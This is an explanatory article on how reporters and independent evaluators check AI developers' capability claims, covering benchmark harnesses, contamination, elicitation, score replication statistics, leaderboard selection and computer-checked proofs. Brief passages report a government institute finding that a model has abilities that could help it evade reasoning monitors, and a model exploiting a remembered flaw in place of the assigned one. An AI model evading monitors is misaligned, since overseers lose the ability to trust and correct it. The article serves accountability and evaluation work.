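# Journalists and independent evaluators as checkers of AI capability claims

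## What is an AI capability claim, and who can check it?

An AI capability claim is a public statement that an AI model can or cannot do something. Most such claims come from developers, the companies that build the models, and reach the public in blog posts, press briefings and technical reports. Customers, investors and governments act on these claims, but few of them could repeat the underlying tests, which may require specialist knowledge, tens of thousands of dollars of computing, or a version of the model that the developer does not sell. News organisations and independent evaluators might check the claims for them. Independent evaluators are organisations that test a developer's models or review its evidence, and that the developer neither owns nor governs.

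### The claims inside one announcement

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It released a newer model in November (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*), but outsiders examined the September launch closely, and that launch contains all the kinds of claim that a checker is likely to meet.

The launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, leads with *benchmark scores*. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare models. OpenAI reported 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the goal as well as the moves. A benchmark score is a claim about a measurement, namely that a specific model got that number on specific tasks under specific conditions.

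The post also contains *demonstrations*, video clips of the model carrying out everyday tasks on a computer. A demonstration shows that the model did a task at least once, but a viewer cannot tell from these clips how often it fails at the same task. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that the clips are edited excerpts.

Another kind of capability claim reports a *single achievement*. For example, OpenAI published a proof, obtained with Astra's help, that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that this holds for 246, and Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered the bound to 240.

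Claims of *broad ability* cover much more than any of these. OpenAI called Astra "the world's best computer use model", and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Franzen (2026) reported in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The statement that a model "does a researcher's work" is also a claim of broad ability, and no single test covers it.

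The last kind of claim is that a model *lacks a dangerous ability*. It usually appears in a different document, the system card, which is the report on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model on the company's own scale of danger levels, where "Critical" is above "High". It rates Astra Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, and concludes that the model does not reach High for AI self-improvement, the ability to do AI research. That last conclusion is the hardest of all these claims to check, because it also covers everything the testers did not try.

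### What checking can mean

The obvious way to check a benchmark score is to repeat the measurement, but the result depends on the scaffold (or "harness"), the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. ARC Prize, the foundation that built ARC-AGI-3, ran Astra in two scaffolds and published both results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard scaffold, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. It scored 99.9% in a scaffold that uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's earlier reasoning and compress long conversations. OpenAI had argued for those settings in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), and any paying programmer can switch them on.

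Both numbers are sound, but OpenAI's comparison was not like for like. It printed Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the 7.8% came from the standard scaffold. A checker could have confirmed the 99.9% without finding this problem. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* compared the two models on the same scaffold and gave 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large increase. The outlet admitted that its own launch story had repeated the mismatched figures.

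Repeating a test does not correct for contamination, the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data, because a contaminated model will get the same inflated score every time. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, where the task is to turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks, but OpenAI warned in the system card that contamination may have made this figure too high. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw from memory and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff, and Astra scored 39%. Contamination may not explain the whole gap, since some of the newer flaws may not permit a full attack, but the 100% score alone is a poor guide to how Astra performs on unfamiliar flaws.

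Checking a claim about a single achievement means checking the output. A mathematician can go through the prime-gap proof line by line without access to Astra, because the proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. But the proof doesn't show how much of the work the model did. OpenAI wrote that Astra "helped establish" the bound, and released an abridged version of the model's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. An outsider can use these materials to confirm the theorem more easily than to determine how much Astra contributed.

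A claim that a model lacks a capability needs harder testing than the developer's own. Testers have to be skilled at elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can, because weak elicitation makes a model look harmless. Google DeepMind once reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research tasks when it allowed the model one attempt at each task. When it recalculated the score with several attempts, it got about 0.72. Refusals can also hide an ability. Astra scored 63% on a 60-question test of hands-on knowledge relevant to making biological weapons, below OpenAI's warning line of 80%. Many of the misses were refusals, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as a right answer to get an upper bound, the score rose to 90%.

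If a developer claims that a model lacks a capability, an outside tester can refute the claim with one success. Repeated failures only make the claim more likely to be true, and OpenAI acknowledged in the card that its evaluations give "a lower bound on potential capabilities". The exact wording of such claims therefore matters. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not "rule out" critical cyber capabilities, which is weaker than saying a model had them. By the September launch, the company had concluded that Astra did have them.

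Finally, a checker can judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion without running tests. Broad claims need this kind of check because nobody can measure "the AGI era" directly. ARC Prize did this in the same post that confirmed the 99.9%. It pointed out that its games have fixed rules and closed goals and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. It called Astra a step change and added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Checkers can make this kind of judgement without access to the model, provided the developer publishes enough about its evidence.

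### The possible checkers

Newsrooms have the widest audience and usually the least access, but they can sometimes check a claim without it. For *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), Forlini, a reporter at Fortune, compared archived snapshots of the launch post and found that several figures had changed within hours. Astra's rate of false statements on an internal test went from 4.2% to 2% and later back to 4.2%. OpenAI replied that most evaluations have a few points of noise and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates. Some of the changes favoured its rival Anthropic.

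Non-profit evaluators specialise in testing. METR measures how well models carry out long tasks and AI research on their own, Epoch AI maintains benchmarks and tracks the field's progress, and Transluce builds tools for examining how models behave. ARC Prize and SecureBio are also non-profit evaluators, and SecureBio tested Astra's biological knowledge before release.

Commercial testers sell their measurements or their expertise. Artificial Analysis runs the same set of tests on all the major models, and its results don't always support a developer's launch slogan. OpenAI introduced Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", but a table further down the same page listed it at 61.2 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, against 60.9 for its predecessor and 65.7 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra led on many other tests in that table, so the slogan is not plainly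 false, but it depends on which measurements are chosen. Another commercial tester, the security company Irregular, tests whether models can break into software and hardware.

Academics mostly help by working out what a test measures and how much one can conclude from it. Government institutes can test for dangers related to national security. The UK's AI Security Institute examined whether Astra could evade people who monitor its reasoning. It found abilities that could help the model do so, but it ran out of time for part of the work and declined to say whether such monitoring is reliable overall.

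### Why the developer's own word is not enough

Scientific results normally go through reviewers before anyone builds on them. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) observe that the main way of comparing AI models has moved from peer-reviewed papers to press releases and company blog posts, which now largely define the state of the art for researchers as well as the public. In these posts, the company selling the model chooses which tests to report.

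A high score in a launch post wins a developer customers, but in a safety report it can require new safeguards. The Critical rating for Astra obliged OpenAI to encrypt and monitor the model, pause internal work that did not comply with the new rules, and have the public version refuse advanced security tasks. A developer therefore gains from strong elicitation when it is marketing a model and from weak elicitation when it is ruling out a danger. Developers have sometimes acted in line with these incentives. OpenAI stated under its launch tables that the scores are "the maximum at any effort", whereas in 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic gave their models a single attempt at the AI research tasks in their safety tests.

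None of this proves bad faith. OpenAI gave Astra the Critical rating itself, and an alarming rating can also advertise a powerful product, so companies do not always have an incentive to understate capabilities. There is also one admitted case of overstatement. Meta denied in 2025 that it had boosted the scores of its Llama 4 model by testing an internal version, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later conceded that the company had "fudged" the results, according to Forlini.

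Missing reasoning is a more common problem than dishonesty. In the safety reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published by June 2025, the companies mostly did not explain how their test results supported their conclusions. OpenAI reported four biology tests for its o3 model. It described the first as close to saturation, the point at which a test is too easy to tell models apart, and o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still concluded that o3 had not crossed its danger threshold, without saying what result would have led it to conclude otherwise. Google DeepMind supported a similar conclusion about Gemini 2.5 Pro with six multiple-choice tests and no human scores for comparison. For one group of three hacking exercises, Anthropic disclosed only that Claude Opus 4 had generally done better than an earlier model, which had already passed two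 of them. The models may well have been safe, but an outsider could not tell from the reports.

Elicitation was a second weakness in those reports. Anthropic got Claude Sonnet 3.6 to score 0.21 on a set of AI research tasks, while METR, an outside evaluator, had got the same model to score 0.51. Anthropic cautioned that the scores were not directly comparable but did not explain the difference, which was many times larger than the improvement it measured between that model and the next.

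The Astra card is better on the first point, at least for biology. For a test of predicting how mutations change a protein, OpenAI stated its threshold (0.60) and Astra's score (0.40), explained that it had chosen the threshold through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and conceded that setting a threshold for the task was difficult. Critics can therefore dispute both the threshold and how it was chosen. The card gives less detail elsewhere. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford University, told Forlini that it omits even the number of questions in the internal test of false statements.

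Readers can draw conclusions from a complete and honest report that its evidence doesn't support. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, treats this as a problem of validity, the degree to which evidence supports an interpretation of a test score. It proposes asking what exactly the claim is, what the developer tested, and whether the two match. Some claims concern a criterion, such as accuracy in arithmetic, which evaluators can measure directly. Others concern a construct, such as "intelligence" or "reasoning", which evaluators can only infer. That inference can fail if the test leaves out important cases, disagrees with established measures, picks up an unrelated skill, or doesn't carry over to other settings. The brief also treats the consequences of how people use a score as part of validity.

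Their short example is the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Solving olympiad problems does not show that a model has expert mathematical reasoning, which also takes common sense, adaptability and an ability to monitor one's own thinking, none of which the contest tests. The model may still have this wider ability, but the score cannot show it. The prime-gap proofs are direct evidence of research mathematics that no olympiad result could provide.

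The brief's longer example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions on which experts with doctorates score about 65%. Salaudeen and colleagues judge that a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer specialised multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It gives incomplete support to a claim about specialised science in general, and very little to a claim of general graduate-level reasoning. They call their grading subjective, and another expert might grade the claims differently. But the three claims clearly differ in breadth, and the evidence for each is the same. Regulators have begun to rely on such evidence. For example, the European Union's AI Act uses benchmark performance to help classify the risk of AI models.

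Developers accept the case for outside checks, in guarded terms. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, names three purposes for such checks in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The first is confirmation, in which an assessor examines the developer's own work by re-running its tests, reviewing whether they measure what they should, or tracing the reasoning from results to safety conclusion. That last review would address the gap in the 2025 reports, and the Forum lists "treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence" among the flaws it can catch. The second is robustness, in which assessors apply their own methods, or attack the model's safeguards as a criminal might, to see whether the conclusion still holds. The third is supplementation, in which assessors lend the developer expertise or staff that it lacks. This can improve a safety report considerably, but the Forum itself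 says that it is less about evaluating claims than about designing specialised tests, so an outside name in a system card does not prove that somebody checked the conclusion.

The Forum acknowledges that re-running tests is costly and may expose trade secrets, that reviewing documents cannot catch mistakes in how someone ran a test, and that few organisations have the skills for any of this work. Its terms also give developers considerable control. Outside assessment complements internal work rather than replacing it, developers decide when and how deeply to involve assessors, and assessors should get only the minimum information they need. The Forum's report covers only safety and leaves out general tests of model performance, which supply most of the numbers in a launch post.

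## How does an outsider check a published test score?

An outsider can check many of the benchmark scores in a launch post by running the benchmark again. This needs no permission if the developer sells access to the model and the questions are public. But the checker has to match a long list of settings, and the people who publish scores often leave some of them out.

The list is long even for GPQA Diamond, one of the simplest benchmarks. The benchmark consists of the 198 hardest questions from GPQA, the graduate-level science test, each with four possible answers.

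### Repeating the test

The checker first needs the same model that was tested, and a product name is not enough to identify it because developers update a model several times under one name. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus in 2024, it compared the model's scores with those OpenAI had published for the original GPT-4 a year earlier. Chan (2024), in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, found that the newer GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks where both had results.

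Scores for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, are also difficult to check because many companies host the same model and some run it badly. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports tests of several popular open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, in which every model's score varied with the host. Some hosts returned empty or cut-off answers. With OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, one host never received the setting for how hard the model should reason, so all three levels performed the same. Hosts made more mistakes with a recent model than with an established one, which makes it harder to check a claim in the week a model launches.

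An outsider next checks which questions each tester used, because two testers who name the same benchmark may not have used the same set. When OpenAI evaluated its models o3 and o4-mini on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, it ran only 477 of the 500 problems because of trouble with the computing environment. If a model solved 70% of those 477 and would have failed the other 23, its score on the full set would be 67%.

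Prompt wording matters less than one might expect, at least on a simple test. Epoch compared four public versions of GPQA Diamond and found that each gives the model different instructions. They also use three different default settings for temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. When Epoch varied both the instructions and the temperature for gpt-oss, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much.

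Older models were more sensitive to the prompt. GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, when OpenAI had it reason step by step, and 87.2% with the method used for its rivals' scores. Chan pointed out that OpenAI compared the higher score with its rivals' scores. Strict marking can lower a score more than any change of prompt. Epoch AI gives no credit for an answer in the wrong format, and one early model, Yi-34B-Chat, averaged 15% on GPQA Diamond, where random guessing would earn 25%.

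The scaffold matters much more when a model has to carry out a task instead of picking an answer. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch found that changing the scaffold alone changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model. The software interface that the tester uses to reach the model can also matter. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported that scores on a customer-service test differed by 23 percentage points between its own interface and the industry's standard one.

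Giving every model the same scaffold makes the comparison fair but may understate what each can do. Tailoring the scaffold to each model reduces that risk but makes the comparison less fair. A buyer choosing between models mostly needs the shared scaffold, while someone who wants to know whether a model could do something dangerous needs the tailored one.

The checker also has to match the number of attempts and the amount of computing that the developer used. A model usually does better when it can submit the most common of many answers or reason for longer. Customers may not be able to buy the developer's highest setting. After the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI raised the score of its older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on an internal version of ExploitBench from 5.5% to 11.5%. It then told Forlini that the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy for Sol, and that it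 was looking into restoring the lower one. No customer could have reproduced the 11.5%. The mistake made the model that OpenAI was replacing look better.

### How large a gap means something

A second run will almost never give the same score, so the checker needs to know how large a gap chance could produce. The usual measure is the standard error. For one run of *n* questions on which the model gets a share *p* right, it is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. At 80% on 198 questions, this is about 2.8 percentage points. Statisticians conventionally allow 1.96 standard errors either way, a range that should cover the true score 95% of the time. A single run at 80% is therefore compatible with a true score between about 74% and 86%.

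Scores on small benchmarks are even less certain. FrontierMath is Epoch's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its research-level part. In Forlini's record of the Astra launch post, the Tier 4 score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83% within about a day. These percentages correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers out of 41, which is very probably the number of problems in the current Tier 4. The score therefore fell by four problems and then rose by two. With 41 problems, the standard error at 83% is nearly 6 points.

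Epoch runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and averages the results, which removes most of the luck of any single run. The average still depends on which 198 questions the benchmark contains, so Epoch's standard errors stay between about 2 and 3 points. With a standard error of 2.5 points, chance could account for any gap below about 4.9 points (1.96 × 2.5).

Epoch AI used this reasoning to check developers' published scores. For each of eight developers, it took the best model it had tested and compared the published GPQA Diamond score with its own. The models were all released between 2023 and 2025. Epoch ran a one-sample z-test at the 5% level for each model. It subtracted its own score from the published one, divided the difference by its standard error, and counted the two scores as different if the result, *z*, was above 1.96 or below −1.96.

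| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Standard error | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | 0.62 |
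| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | 0.15 |
| Mistral Large (Mistral) | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −1.00 |

All eight scores passed the check, and none came close to the threshold. Seven were the developers' own measurements. Mistral had not published a GPQA score, so for the eighth Epoch used one from another tester that Mistral had endorsed. On this benchmark, then, the developers reported their results accurately.

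The study could have missed a small exaggeration. Six of the seven self-reported scores are higher than Epoch's, and the average difference across all seven is about one point. Seven coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about one time in eight, so this is weak evidence. But the z-test is also less sensitive than it could be, because most of Epoch's standard error comes from uncertainty about how a model would do on other, similar questions. The developers presumably used the same 198 questions as Epoch, so the choice of questions cannot explain a gap between their scores and Epoch's. If random variation between runs were the only source of error, the standard error for 16 runs of GPT-5 would be at most about 0.6 points instead of 2.2. A question-by-question comparison could detect smaller gaps, but it would require the individual answers from the developers' runs.

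Epoch warns that the result may not carry over to other benchmarks and that it covers only one model per developer. The second limit matters because Epoch did not reproduce the score Anthropic claimed for an older model, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond, while Epoch got 55%, give or take 3 points, across 16 runs. That gap is more than three standard errors, too large for chance. Epoch believes that different settings caused it but could not identify which ones.

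Chan concluded in 2024 that specific claims about benchmark performance are "almost always correct", but that the headlines built on them are often misleading. The GPQA results fit the conclusion about specific claims, and two disputes from 2025 fit the one about headlines.

### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

OpenAI unveiled its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024 with a score of 25.2% on FrontierMath, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. No model on the market had scored above about 2%. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, but this became public only that day. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, as saying in the livestream that o3 reached its score "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model used a great deal of computing on each problem.

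Outsiders could not buy o3 until April 2025. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch then tested the released model and published its result on 18 April. The score was about 10%. *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* (Gülen, 2025) reports OpenAI's explanation that it had tuned the released version for speed.

The two tests differed in at least one other way. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists one set of 180 problems dated November 2024 and another of 290 dated February 2025. OpenAI's December run cannot have used the later set, and some of the gap may come from easier problems in the earlier one. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap, because the 15-point difference is about four times its standard error. The standard errors of the two scores are about 3.2 points for 25.2% of 180 problems and 1.8 points for 10% of 290.

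OpenAI's claim was probably true of the system it tested in December, and Chen did mention the settings, but it was not true of the o3 that customers got. Anyone who took the 25% as a forecast of the product's score would have overestimated it by a factor of two and a half. Epoch tested a different version, so its measurement could not show whether the December figure was right, and the main evidence for that figure is still OpenAI's own statement.

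Both measurements also relied on faulty problems, which neither exposed because rerunning a benchmark cannot reveal a wrong answer key unless someone also reads the problems. In May 2026 a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* disclosed that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch corrected 123 problems in the three easier tiers and removed 5, according to the changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch now puts the old error rate in those tiers at 43%, and rescales old scores as if a perfect model would have got 57%. If the faulty problems were spread evenly, the two o3 scores become roughly 44% and 18%. Both suggest more mathematical ability than the original scores did, but the ratio between them is unchanged, so the correction doesn't affect the dispute.

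### Meta's Llama 4 and the LMArena leaderboard

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, rates models by visitors' votes instead of an answer key. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses and its opponents' strength. On the usual scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

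The programmer Willison (2025) recorded the main statements in the Llama 4 dispute on his blog. According to his copy of the April 2025 launch announcement, Meta reported a rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reported that this rating put it second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. The downloadable Maverick was a different model. LMArena objected that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the experimental model to please human voters. The site then tightened its rules and released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the experimental model gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with many emoticons.

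Because Meta had published the weights, LMArena could test the released Maverick too. It came 32nd, according to a user's post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

Voters really did give the 1417 rating to a Meta model, which Meta had labelled experimental. The rules did not forbid customised entries, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted, but Meta had not disclosed that the result did not apply to the version people could download. Yann LeCun later said that Meta had "fudged" its results, which is a harsher description but a fair one if the announcement is judged by what readers would take from it. However, Meta's GPQA score for Maverick is one of the eight that held up.

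In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on about 2 million votes and found that LMArena let a few favoured developers test several versions in private and publish only the result they liked. They counted 27 private models from Meta between January and March 2025, just before the Llama 4 launch, 10 from Google and none from academic groups.

Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even when each score is measured fairly. Luck affects every rating, and the version that scores highest is likely to have been luckier than average. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by entering two identical copies of one of their own models under different names. The copies got 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model got 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

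The ratings of the identical copies had margins of error of about ±20 points, so the difference between them was noise. If those are 95% margins, the standard error is about 10 points, and the highest-rated of 27 identical copies would be rated about 20 points too high on average. An extra 20 points means winning only about 53% of the votes against an otherwise equal opponent, but it can move a model up several places on a crowded leaderboard. A developer that tests 27 different versions can gain more, because it can also learn which style voters prefer.

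Singh and colleagues did not have the scores of Meta's private models, so they could not calculate how much Meta gained. Most of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. They propose that LMArena publish every score, including those of private entries, and cap the number of versions a developer can test at once. Both rules would be simple to enforce. An outsider could collect new votes on the released model, which would remove the luck involved in picking the best score from several private versions, but not the advantage of tuning a model to voters' taste.

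### What independent testers add

Few readers will re-run a benchmark, but they can look up whether somebody else has. EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards for Journalists*, a guide to a public database of test results, advises reporters to check who measured a score, how fully they documented it, and whether two scores reported for one benchmark used the same questions and scoring. It also warns reporters not to report a blank in the database as a failure, because a blank means that nobody reported a result.

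Commercial testers now supply many of these second measurements. Artificial Analysis gives all models the same prompts and scoring rules. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, if a model's interface fails, the company tries again up to 30 times, reviews by hand any question that still fails, and withholds results that persistent failures have distorted. These steps guard against some of the hosting problems that Epoch found.

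An independent tester can also measure something that developers have little reason to advertise. Artificial Analysis has a benchmark that tests what a model does when it doesn't know a fact. Jackson, Keating and colleagues' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes the first version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. When it launched in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The current version has 3,000 questions, which models answer without tools such as web search.

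The "hallucination rate" in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is easy to misread. It is defined as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. It measures how often a model answers wrongly when it could have declined to answer.

The leading models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported late October 2026 rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for the newer Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported November rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. The test has thousands of questions, so the gaps between Google's models and the rest are too large to be due to chance.

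A hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of all its answers are false. The benchmark's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so subtracting it from a model's accuracy gives the percentage of all questions the model answered wrongly. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy of any model, 79%, and a net score of 67, so it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. That is more than half of the 21% it did not get right, a hallucination rate of about 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon got only 58% right but answered 4% or 5% of all questions wrongly. A user who can check the answers may prefer Fable, and one who cannot may be safer with Carbon.

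GPT-6 Astra got 4.2% on OpenAI's internal test of false statements and 50% on a test by Artificial Analysis. These results don't contradict each other, because the tests use different questions and may calculate their percentages from different totals. Readers can look up exactly what the 50% means, but they can't do this for the 4.2%.

Artificial Analysis can also look for signs of contamination, because it publishes only some of its questions. If models had learned the published questions in training, they would do better on those than on the secret ones. Across 86 models, net scores on the two sets differed by an average of 0.2 points, with the published questions slightly harder. This is good evidence that publishing those questions has not distorted the results so far.

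Independent testers also change their tests, which makes their old and new scores hard to compare. GPT-6 Astra scored 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index when it launched. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave the same model 53 at the end of September, and by November it scored 57 on a version of the index with new and revised tests. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 62, 5 points higher. Someone who compared the two models' launch scores would conclude that OpenAI had made almost no progress between September and November.

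## How are mathematical results claimed for AI checked?

An outsider can check a mathematical proof more easily than a benchmark score, because checking a proof requires neither the model nor its settings. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science with proofs that a computer can check. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, wrote that anyone could download those proofs and verify them in minutes, whereas checking lags in engineering, biotechnology and defence. People need much longer to work out the significance of a proof than to confirm that it is valid.

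### What the computer checks

OpenAI's computer-checked proofs use Lean, a programming language for mathematics. An author writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in Lean's exact notation, and a small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. The kernel applies these rules consistently throughout a long proof, whereas a human referee may tire.

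Lean also lets an author skip a step with a placeholder or add an axiom, an assumption that the kernel accepts without proof. A checker therefore has to look up what the finished theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms, and any others need an explanation. For example, *Formally Verified a Millennium Prize Problem in Coq Yang-Mills Mass Gap*, by shariq81, announced a proof of a famous open problem in February 2026. The proof was written in Coq, a system similar to Lean, and had 657 verified parts, but it also relied on four added axioms. Coq could confirm only that the conclusion follows if those axioms are true, and it could not check whether the conclusion matched the famous problem. Mathematicians still regarded the problem as open nine months later.

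noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes how OpenAI made its summer results easier to inspect. An index file lists the twelve main theorems, where to find each one, and which axioms it uses, so a mathematician who wants to know what the computer proved can read twelve statements instead of 249 pages. The same file gives the review status as "agent-reviewed", and noze points out that peer review had not begun.

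The words "formal proof" in an announcement do not guarantee any of this. In February 2026 OpenAI wrote that an internal version of GPT-5.2 had spent about 12 hours on a problem in theoretical physics and produced a formal proof of a formula. In *OpenAI Result in Theoretical Physics*, a discussion on a forum for Lean users, Huschenbeth (2026) noted that OpenAI had not explained what this formal proof was or which language it was written in.

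### What people still have to judge

Even a complete Lean proof can fail to support the announcement made about it, because the formal statement may not match the theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ for any whole number *n* greater than 2. If someone leaves "positive" out of the formal statement, Lean will accept 0³ + 1³ = 1³ as a counterexample, and they could announce that the theorem is false when it is true. Someone who knows the subject has to read the formal statement and its definitions to catch such a mistake.

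Lean also cannot check whether a theorem is new or whose ideas the proof uses. Answering these questions requires knowledge of the literature. The first public embarrassment over AI and mathematics research was about novelty.

### The olympiad and the Erdős problems

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Both models solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42. Three former medallists marked OpenAI's answers for the company and had to agree on each score. The olympiad's own coordinators marked Google DeepMind's answers by the rules they apply to contestants. Both models wrote in ordinary prose instead of Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, so each score depended on human markers.

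Google DeepMind's score was therefore better verified than OpenAI's, but OpenAI published its solutions, so any competent mathematician could mark them again. Neither group of markers could confirm how the models had worked. Gregor Dolinar, the olympiad's president, said the organisers could not confirm how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had helped. Much of the press coverage was about a dispute over whether OpenAI had announced its result too early, which did not affect whether the scores were correct.

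In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left behind hundreds of open questions. The problems were listed on a website run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that contained the solutions. Weil deleted the post within days.

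A Lean check would not have caught this mistake, because a solution can be correct and already published. Bloom could catch it because he maintained the list, and reporters brought his correction to readers who would never have seen his reply. GPT-5's search was still useful, since mathematicians can easily miss an old paper, but searching the literature is a different ability from solving an open problem.

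Seven months later, OpenAI had a new result on an Erdős problem, the planar unit distance problem. Erdős posed it in 1946, asking how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and expected the number to grow only slightly faster than *n*. On 20 May 2026, according to noze, an internal OpenAI model found arrangements with *n*^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero, which is much faster growth. Tech Jack Solutions reported that Bloom was among the verifiers, and argued that the involvement of a researcher known for catching AI overstatements made the claim more credible than an ordinary company announcement, though not certain. That is a sensible way for a reporter to treat a result before the proof is available, but the reporter needs to find out whether the named expert checked the proof or only gave advice.

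### A proof announced before anyone could read it

In September 2026 OpenAI said it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down. The Next Web reported that OpenAI made the claim on a press call without publishing the proof, so outsiders did not yet have a proof to check.

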